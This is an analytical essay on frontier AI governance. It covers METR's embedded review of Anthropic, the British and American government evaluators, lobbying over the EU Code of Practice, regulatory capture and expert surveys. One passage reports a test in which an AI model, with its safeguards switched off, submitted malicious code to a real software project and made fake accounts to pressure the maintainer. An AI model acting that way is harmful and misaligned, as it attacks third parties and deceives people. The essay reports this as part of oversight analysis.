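Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's criticisms but did not, so an enrolled evaluator can still dissent. How far that dissent can go is less certain. METR agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic did not have to choose between allowing a harsh verdict and protecting a valuable model. A reviewer who needs a company's permission to publish may also soften a draft before the company sees it, and the public might not learn of a review the company blocked.

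#### Six people inside the company

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it would give METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

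The new access soon led to a more specific disagreement, over how to describe the amount AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic said that the speedup was large but less than twofold. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of AI progress as "dramatic acceleration". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

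The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Both of Anthropic's statements were defensible, but readers of the public one would have thought the company was comfortably below its threshold. METR could correct that impression only because it had seen both versions. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, though there is no public evidence that METR's work prompted this.

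Readers could not check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Keeping it private could slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and the stated reason does not show which motive mattered more. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

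In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, Cotra (2026) argued that outsiders may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argued that if evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to hire friendly ones without being noticed. She thought METR had come close to this standard in its August investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The November assessment fell well short of it, even though METR had much deeper access to the company.

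### The British and American institutes

In most cases, developers decide whether to give the two main government evaluators access, though they did not create these evaluators and cannot choose who works there.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models before release for misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of their safeguards. It sets its own methods and keeps the details confidential to prevent manipulation (techUK, 2024), since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them. It publishes selected results but withholds proprietary or security-sensitive information. It does not intend its evaluations to certify models as safe or unsafe.

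The institute therefore controls the test, but the company controls access to the model and decides what to do about the result. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they were working voluntarily with the British institute and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards. A company has good reason to give testers access if it expects a list of weaknesses it can fix.

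In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards against hacking to measure the model's full abilities. The model then submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, which neither side had planned for. The institute said that no harm resulted, and in October it reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* that newer Claude models attacked less often. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute could investigate and publish, but it had no legal power to make Anthropic withdraw the model. Britain had still not announced compulsory testing before release when eWeek covered the question in August 2026 in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

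The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements allow tests before and after release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can use these models to see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

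The center described the work as national security testing. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A change of government could therefore alter what the testers look for even if no company changed its framework. None of this requires a company to treat the center's findings as a threshold under its own framework.

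CAISI differs from its British counterpart mainly in that its parent, the Commerce Department, also administers export controls, which the department used in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. That power does not depend on the testing agreements, but a developer has to take a bad test result more seriously when it comes from an office of the same department.

### Whether developers can go around the evaluators

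| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer invites it | The government created it; the developer grants access | The government created it; the developer signs an agreement |
| Who sets the scope | METR and the developer | The institute | The center and the developer, with a focus on national security |
| Who can publish | METR, after any redactions; Anthropic also had a veto over the October review | The institute, which publishes selected results | The center, within its duties of confidentiality |
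| What follows from a bad result | Publicity, and whatever the developer decides | Advice to the developer, and publicity if the institute publishes | Advice to the developer; the government may act under other laws |

Developers can release a model without the approval of any of these evaluators, so none of the evaluators is an obligatory passage point in Callon's sense. Each can help or embarrass a developer, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

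Anthropic's policy comes closest to making outside review compulsory. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain at least one full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. "Highly capable" means Anthropic itself has concluded that the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The requirement therefore applies only after the company reaches a conclusion that is inconvenient for it. After its November announcement, such reviews should be compulsory for the models concerned if Anthropic redacts their reports as heavily as before.

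For a full review, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. Anthropic may redact their copy of the report only as needed to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. The reviewers assess the report's reasoning, state where they disagree and judge whether the redactions in the public version were justified. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

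METR's reviewers did not have that freedom in October, because Anthropic could veto their text. The likely explanation is that the company had not yet concluded that any model was highly capable, so METR's work fell outside the compulsory process. The policy promised better terms than METR had, but only for reviews done after the company reached that conclusion.

Even a full review may come too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report and decide what to develop or release. Anthropic then informs the board and the Trust. Within a week of doing so, it sends the report to the external reviewers and asks for comments within 30 days. The executives must consider any outside feedback already available, but they don't have to wait for more, and no clause requires them to stop if the reviewers object. Anthropic says it will try to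 have reviews finished before the board and the Trust see a report, and may require this later.

A developer that wants credibility has a greater need for an evaluator, but it can choose among several. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. A wider choice brings in more expertise but also makes a severe evaluator easier to replace. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but it has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly because the two announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude.

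Callon's term better describes the evaluators' own situation. The developer is their passage point, because they cannot study an unreleased model, its training or its use inside the company unless the developer gives them access. Open models are an exception. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing an agreement, because anyone could download the weights. Evaluators would also depend less on developers where laws or pledges oblige developers to accept outsiders, as the European Code usually does and as companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

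### Credibility for the company, capacity for the state

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. SE Gyges thought that presenting METR as a real check looked like an attempt to evade oversight.

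The essay also uses METR's disclosures to question its independence. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's rules for full reviews exclude reviewers with current ties of that kind, but not friends, former partners or people who share an office building.

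The objection that METR's reviewers lack authority is harder to answer than the one about their friendships. They criticised Anthropic publicly despite their social ties, but even a reviewer without any could not have stopped a release. Bank supervisors have legal authority to back their warnings, and even INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, relied on a federal regulator that could close a plant. METR had its role because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic could end that role.

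Evaluation can also serve as advertising. A company that invites inspectors gains a reputation for openness whatever they find, and a finding that its model is dangerously capable shows customers and investors that the product is powerful. The speedup that METR examined as a possible danger appeared within days in Anthropic's prospectus, where a reader might see it as a reason to buy the shares. This does not make the finding false or METR complicit, but it does mean that a company may lose less from an alarming report about what its model can do than from one about how badly it controls the model. By that measure, METR's October criticism of Anthropic's monitoring was the more damaging kind of report.

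When the British government founded its institute, it gave the usual reply to such criticism in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It argued that governments needed to understand AI better to regulate it well, that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments had the secret knowledge needed for some national security tests. On this view, a voluntary evaluation is worth doing even if the company ignores it, because the evaluators learn how to do the work before a law depends on them.

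There is some evidence that voluntary testing helps governments build the capacity to regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, published its testing software for others to use and began joint tests with the Americans. METR now gives technical help to the European AI Office, so some of what it learned from voluntary work has already reached a regulator that can fine companies. But by August 2026 Britain had nearly three years of testing experience and still relied on the companies' consent, with no law that required a test.

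Cotra raises a problem that more authority would not solve. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. For now, she wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish it in enough detail that rival developers can try the same measures on their own systems and outside scientists can argue about the results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said of the METR team at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A regulator can apply a published test to every company, but would find it much harder to adopt the judgement of six people who have seen evidence that one company will not let them describe.

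## Whose interests the frameworks serve

METR reviews Anthropic on terms that Anthropic sets. Officials who write rules about frameworks also depend on the developers, mostly for technical knowledge, and critics suspect that companies have used this dependence to get rules that suit them. Meeting attendance records cannot show whether this happened, because a company can attend every meeting without influencing the rules, or get the rules it wants because the drafters already agreed with it.

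One informative way to assess influence is to compare each party's written requests with the changes in the next draft, counting the requests that failed as well as those that succeeded. Even a close match may have another cause. Influence can also be useful, as when a company persuades officials to drop an unworkable test. That is not regulatory capture, which *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers.

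### Discrimination and outside assessment in the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice suits this comparison because its drafters published three drafts before the final text of July 2025, and some of the lobbying papers are public. Independent experts chaired four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, campaign groups and universities. The first draft drew on nearly 430 submissions.

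The first draft of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, from November 2024, required every signatory to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. In December the drafters added a category of "additional risks for consideration", which companies could treat as optional.

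Torchio and Goodgeri (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say that discrimination became optional at this point. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* dates the change to the third draft, of March 2025. The later date is more likely, because Google and Microsoft were still asking for the change when they commented on the second draft. The campaign group saw confidential papers in which both companies asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional.

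Google objected to compulsory third-party risk assessments in a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, because they could expose intellectual property and cause bottlenecks. The German parliament's public lobbying register lists six submissions on the Code that Google sent to ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025, one of them 102 pages long. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, registered the opposite demand, that the Code require testing by qualified and independent third parties.

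| Google's request on the second draft | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Make large-scale discrimination optional | Optional | Fundamental rights are on the list of risk types to consider, but discrimination is not among the four dangers every framework must cover |
| No compulsory third-party risk assessment | Requirement strengthened | Requirement kept, with exemptions |
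| No prescribed performance indicators | Indicators dropped | None |
| Only "reasonable efforts" for copyright checks | "Reasonable efforts" for checks on other people's datasets | Duties mostly limited to data gathered by web crawling |

Google got three of its four requests in March. The copyright request is the closest match in wording, but "reasonable efforts" is a stock legal phrase that the drafters could have used without Google's suggestion. The failed request would have removed the main outside check on a developer's own assessment.

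The drafters gave two reasons for moving discrimination. They thought that other parts of the AI Act, and laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt with it better. They also read the Act as limiting systemic risks to those that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities. The Act's definition of systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models supports that reading. But the definition was already law in November 2024, when the drafters made discrimination compulsory, so it alone cannot explain why they changed their minds four months later.

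*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), disputed both reasons. The platform law's duty to assess risks covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. CDT also cited research that found larger models were more prejudiced against African American English even though they understood it better. If so, this harm can grow with capability and would meet even the drafters' narrow test. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that assessing such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe, *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

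The objections had some effect. The final Code has no separate list of optional risks, and under its safety and security chapter signatories are to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome this as the end of the hierarchy, but some of it remains in practice, because a company always has to cover the Code's four named dangers but deals with discrimination only if its own analysis identifies it as systemic.

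Other pressures could also explain the March changes. The Commission was promising to cut regulation, and in February its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Code would not create "any extra burden". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the American government also objected to the Code, but the government's letter became public in late April, too late to be a likely cause of the third draft. The record is good evidence that in March companies got much of what they had asked for, but weaker evidence that they got it because they asked.

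### Access and the power not to sign

Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence, based their account of the process on leaked papers and interviews with insiders, many of them anonymous. They found that the companies developing the models had their own workshops with the working group chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said the promised minutes never arrived.

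Those organisations took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through a platform where others could vote for them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular questions. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The first workshop for civil society came after the third draft, when, according to a participant from the free-expression group Article 19, the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

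Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did in the large meetings, but attendance there is little evidence of who could talk with the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

The consultants who helped run the process also had ties to the companies. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera belonged to Accenture, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple were paying corporate members of the Centre for European Policy Studies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic. The contractors mostly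 organised meetings, but sources said they also summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given them some influence over which points were conveyed clearly.

Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the code's drafting process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical for many groups to follow. Torchio and Goodgeri think the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully but became less open from about the time of the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accuses the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the process neared its end.

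The companies' strongest advantage was probably that the Code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A civil society representative told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so officials would concede "enough to get them to sign". Reporters Without Borders walked out in protest, but a campaign group's departure could not make the Code fail the way a boycott by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could have. In Callon's terms, the companies' consent had become an obligatory passage point for the officials.

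That power had limits. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that in March twelve European industry associations called the third draft encouraging "but still insufficient". The final text still required outside assessment. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) reported that Google signed anyway, while warning that the Code could slow AI development in Europe. By September only one of the largest companies had refused. Companies may ask for more than they expect to get, so a failed request does not prove that they disliked the result as a whole.

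### The same people in several places

Many of the people who shaped the European Code also worked on American rules. CSIS cites Yoshua Bengio, who campaigned for California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 shortly before he helped draft the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the *California Report*. Many civil society organisations also worked on both sides of the Atlantic, some with money from the same philanthropic funders. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented almost everywhere, which is hard to avoid when so few companies can build the most capable models.

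CSIS found that voices from the Global South were "conspicuously absent", but left others to examine the reasons and consequences. People in those countries use the models and would suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack that a model made possible, so they have a stake even in the narrowest list of catastrophes. Because they were absent, nobody knows whether they would have chosen the same list.

People also move between these organisations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, whose Carnegie study defends California's approach, disclose in their contributor notes that six of the study's eighteen writers and advisers had changed jobs by the time it appeared. Two had gone to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and the others to Anthropic, OpenAI, a Californian agency and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

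The last of these, Marta Ziosi, had also compared company frameworks with international standards and been a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Code. Kevin Wei, another of the Carnegie writers, led the interview study of regulatory capture. The field is so small that even people who study its conflicts of interest work with those who write the rules.

None of these moves shows that anyone changed a text to please a future employer. Specialists tend to change jobs within their field, and an agency that hires someone who understands the models may become harder to mislead. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid offending one, and public records would rarely reveal such caution. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of mechanisms that can lead to capture, most often attempts to shape public debate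 or to avoid existing law. According to the University of Edinburgh's summary, the instances include former policymakers going on to work for or advise AI companies. The count shows how common these methods are, but researchers would have to compare drafts to find out how often they work.

Common ideas come partly from shared jobs and funders, and partly from the community that formed around the risk of AI catastrophe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is an ethnography of that community. It treats the community as an "epistemic culture", a group with its own habits for producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge, and traces it to three ideas: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources; existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparable; and AI safety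 itself.

They found that the community develops and spreads these ideas in four ways: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. A newcomer might read about the danger on a forum, get advice on which job would reduce it, and write research that cites the community's forecasts. Much of the 2023 argument over responsible scaling policies took place on such forums, among people who already agreed that catastrophe was the main concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point, that researchers who built their own institutions escaped the burdens of academia but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

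This helps to explain why METR and Anthropic could settle so quickly on capability thresholds for weapons and automated research, but it does not show that they were wrong. Ahmed and colleagues described the AI safety community in depth but did not examine parallel ones, so their study cannot show whether AI safety researchers are more insular than, say, researchers on algorithmic discrimination, who also have their own conferences and funders.

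### What seventeen interviews found

Most lobbying happens in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had observed it. In January and February 2024 they held seventeen interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, about American policy on general-purpose AI. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with American civil society organisations or funders, and four with think tanks in the EU and Britain. They approached nobody who was then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees spoke anonymously, and two members of the team coded the transcripts independently.

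| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including ordinary lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence through researchers and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management: shaping what policymakers know | 9 |
| Status: policymakers defer to prestigious people and companies | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

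Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, whereas in the economist George Stigler's older theory of capture, established companies seek strict rules to keep out new competitors. Some interviewees also feared that regulation would emphasise certain goals at the expense of others, a concern similar to the complaint about discrimination in the European Code.

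The interviewees named fourteen goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in fifteen interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. These differences in priorities make capture hard to diagnose, because people can disagree about whether a rule reflects capture or a sensible priority. For example, a law that deals only with mass casualties looks like a success to someone who ranks that danger first, but a diversion to someone who ranks fairness first.

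The counts need some caution. Wei showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, so the answers partly reflect the table. The sample was small and partly recruited through personal referrals. The interviews record what informed people believed in early 2024, before most of the frameworks and all of the American laws about them existed.

Agenda-setting nevertheless fits the history of frameworks well. Anthropic published its policy before any legislature had a bill, which helped make "does the company have a framework?" the natural question for legislators to ask. METR, a nonprofit that does not sell models, did as much to set that agenda, though its reasons for wanting the question asked only partly overlap with Anthropic's.

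### Who gains from a narrow list of dangers

Developers benefit most from discretion and from control over timing. CSIS suggests that companies prefer flexible rules because these let them make decisions that suit their own structure and products, which does not necessarily mean they want less safety. It notes that many of the rules it compared do not require a named senior person to oversee the framework, and thinks company resistance may be one reason. Google complained that writing reports every six months would keep essential staff from their main work. Under the final European Code, a developer need not give regulators its full report on a model until it releases the model. Torchio and Goodgeri warn that officials could then learn of a dangerous new ability too late, and want interim reports during development.

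This discretion is usually defended on the grounds that developers know most about their own models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts this but warns that officials who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to dominant companies with a stake in the answer. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge. The defence is strong on technical matters, such as whether a filter can stop a determined attacker. It is much weaker on which harms a law should cover, because knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority to rank discrimination below cyberattacks.

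The charge that large companies use safety rules to keep out smaller ones does not fit the American laws well. California's revenue threshold, for example, spares start-ups most of the cost. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors in recent decades, and that lawyers, media companies, hospitals and universities, whose work AI threatens, might put just as much pressure on a central regulator. These points are a fair reply to Stigler's theory, but they do not address the interviewees' main fear, that companies would lobby for weaker rules.

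Thresholds can still be set to target particular rivals. Michigan's bill would cover a developer that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on such models in a year. CSIS thinks its sponsors chose these figures to cover DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost only about $6 million. New York considered and then dropped a similar rule for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. The established American companies would have gained from a law that also bound a low-cost competitor, but the bills do not show that the companies asked for one.

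Researchers who fear catastrophe gain attention and money for the dangers they consider most urgent. Their interests often conflict with those of the companies, as when the Future of Life Institute and Google took opposite sides on outside testing. Governments gain a way to pursue national security without regulating everything else an AI company does. Weapons and cyberattacks already concern defence and intelligence agencies, which have the staff and classified information to assess them. Agencies that enforce civil rights law have no comparable role in the frameworks.

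People harmed by existing AI systems gain least from the frameworks. Suppose a model used in benefits offices wrongly denies $600 each to two million people. Their combined loss of $1.2 billion exceeds the threshold for a catastrophe in California's law. But the law would not cover it, because it counts only property damage from a few kinds of incident. Most company frameworks would not cover it either, though Cohere's might.

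Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, argues that the word "safety" helps hide this choice. Wang compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which treats discrimination as a safety problem, with California's Senate Bill 1047, which dealt mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a boundary object because different communities can use the term without agreeing on a definition. Wang also argues that people who speak of protecting humanity as a whole avoid the question "safety for whom?" Kamala Harris, then vice-president, raised the same question at the 2023 British AI summit, when she asked whether it was not existential for a woman to be threatened with deepfake pictures by an abusive partner.

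Star might have objected that a word does not become a boundary object just because people read it differently. Wang does give an example of joint work, American controls on chip exports, which people worried about China and people worried about extinction can both support. Frameworks and laws are less ambiguous than the word. A legislature that defines a catastrophe in deaths and dollars answers Wang's question fairly exactly, and its answer leaves out the woman in Harris's example.

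*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simple view that AI safety covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It finds that people in the field often talk and organise as if it covered less. A company or legislature that adopts the field's narrower usage can leave out discrimination without having to argue that it matters less.

The best defence of the narrow list is that it made agreement possible. METR's 2023 proposal could appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. A framework that also defined fair hiring or acceptable political speech might have attracted far fewer signatures. A harm that could kill millions may also deserve its own rules even when other harms are more common, much as nuclear plants have their own regulator.

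This defence depends on other laws covering what the frameworks leave out. Europe has more of those laws than the United States, but CDT still found large gaps in them. The developers, evaluators and officials who accepted a narrow list were also mostly giving up other people's concerns, so their easy agreement is poor evidence that those concerns were less important. The European Commission is due to review the Code by 2027, and Torchio and Goodgeri want discrimination named in it then.

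## Whether similar frameworks mean that experts agree

The developers, evaluators and officials who settled on a short list of catastrophes may still have made the choice most experts would have made. That depends on what experts agree about, which could be that a developer should have a framework, what it should contain, or how much risk is acceptable. They could agree on the first two and disagree on the third, just as two engineers can agree that a bridge needs a weight limit and a sign stating it, but disagree about whether the limit should be ten tonnes or forty.

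### A survey from before the first framework

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its policy, and 51 experts (55.4 per cent) replied. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Comparisons between groups used 25 respondents from AI companies, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society.

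| Practice | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have third parties audit models | 1.8 |
| Pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Have an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Have third parties audit governance | 1.3 |
| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |
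| Let other developers scrutinise models | 0.7 |
| Avoid deploying models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other developers before deployment | 0.4 |

On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. Only 16 per cent disagreed with the most disputed practice, avoiding jumps in capability. Company staff were less keen on pausing than other respondents (1.4 against 1.9), but there were so few respondents that the gap could be due to chance.

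Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had increased agreement. For example, two people could both endorse a pause while one was thinking of a model that coaches an undergraduate through making a toxin and the other of a model that designs a new pathogen unaided. The researchers also did not ask respondents for their reasons, and they mostly chose people with a track record in this field. The respondents approved nearly everything on the list, but when asked what was missing, they suggested another 50 practices, only two of which came from more than one person.

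The survey is therefore good evidence that specialists agreed on testing models for dangerous capabilities before any company had a framework. It is weaker evidence that they agreed on what a framework should contain, partly because Schuett and colleagues based some of the survey's statements on what companies already did or planned. It is no evidence that they agreed on how much risk is acceptable, because the statements described practices rather than limits.

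Companies also left out some measures that experts had approved. In 2023, survey respondents, including many who worked for AI companies, supported risk officers and internal audit, yet most of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 committed to neither.

### Later verdicts

More than 100 experts contributed to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), including a panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report described frameworks as the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but called their effectiveness "uncertain". Few outsiders had checked whether companies complied, since most frameworks were new, companies published little and there was no standard audit. Like the SaferAI team, Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks seldom set numerical limits on risk. They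 also cited a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept some promises much better than others.

Their comparison of the twelve frameworks also shows sharp differences in what companies would do if a model reached the top tier. In the versions they compared, OpenAI and Meta would stop developing the model, while NVIDIA would write a detailed risk assessment and seek approval from an independent committee, which could be its own AI ethics committee.

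This is the broadest expert assessment of frameworks so far, but it mostly records agreement about the state of the evidence. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they include a disclaimer that the text may not represent the views of any particular contributor. They also narrowed the scope for 2026, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. Some contributors had already worked on the subject. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who led a chapter, had helped to score the frameworks, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers.

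The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly records contributors' agreement on what researchers should study, including how to assess the risk of losing control of a model, but a shared list of research questions does not specify when a developer should stop.

Reviewers have to be more definite when they give companies grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that this approach penalised developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mistral argued that its customers could build in the controls they needed, and that letting a few companies decide in private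 what was safe for everyone was also risky.

The argument reflects a real disagreement about what frameworks should contain, although Mistral has an interest in making it. Most frameworks rely on filters and access limits, and people who download a model can remove its filters. An open-weight developer can therefore promise far fewer of these safeguards unless it changes how it releases models. The experts surveyed in 2023 were also less united on open release. About 14 per cent disagreed with the statement against openly releasing unsafe models, one of the highest levels of disagreement in the survey.

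### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it had organised. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it races to build AI that improves itself. The center also accused Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

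The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. The founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against several of the ideas behind AI safety work, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

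The 2026 signatories could hardly agree on a capability threshold, because a framework strict enough for PauseAI would stop work that Verdon wants to speed up. They share a complaint about one company but propose no standard that it should have met. METR's 2023 proposal also appealed to people with opposite fears, but it called for developers to make a conditional promise.

The number of signatures also does not show what share of experts agrees, because people chose whether to sign and many of the best-known signatories are mathematicians, lawyers or writers. Some signatories do know the subject well. Stephen Casper helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, and Thomas Dietterich was one of its senior advisers. Experts who contribute to a cautious joint text may therefore hold much sharper views of their own.

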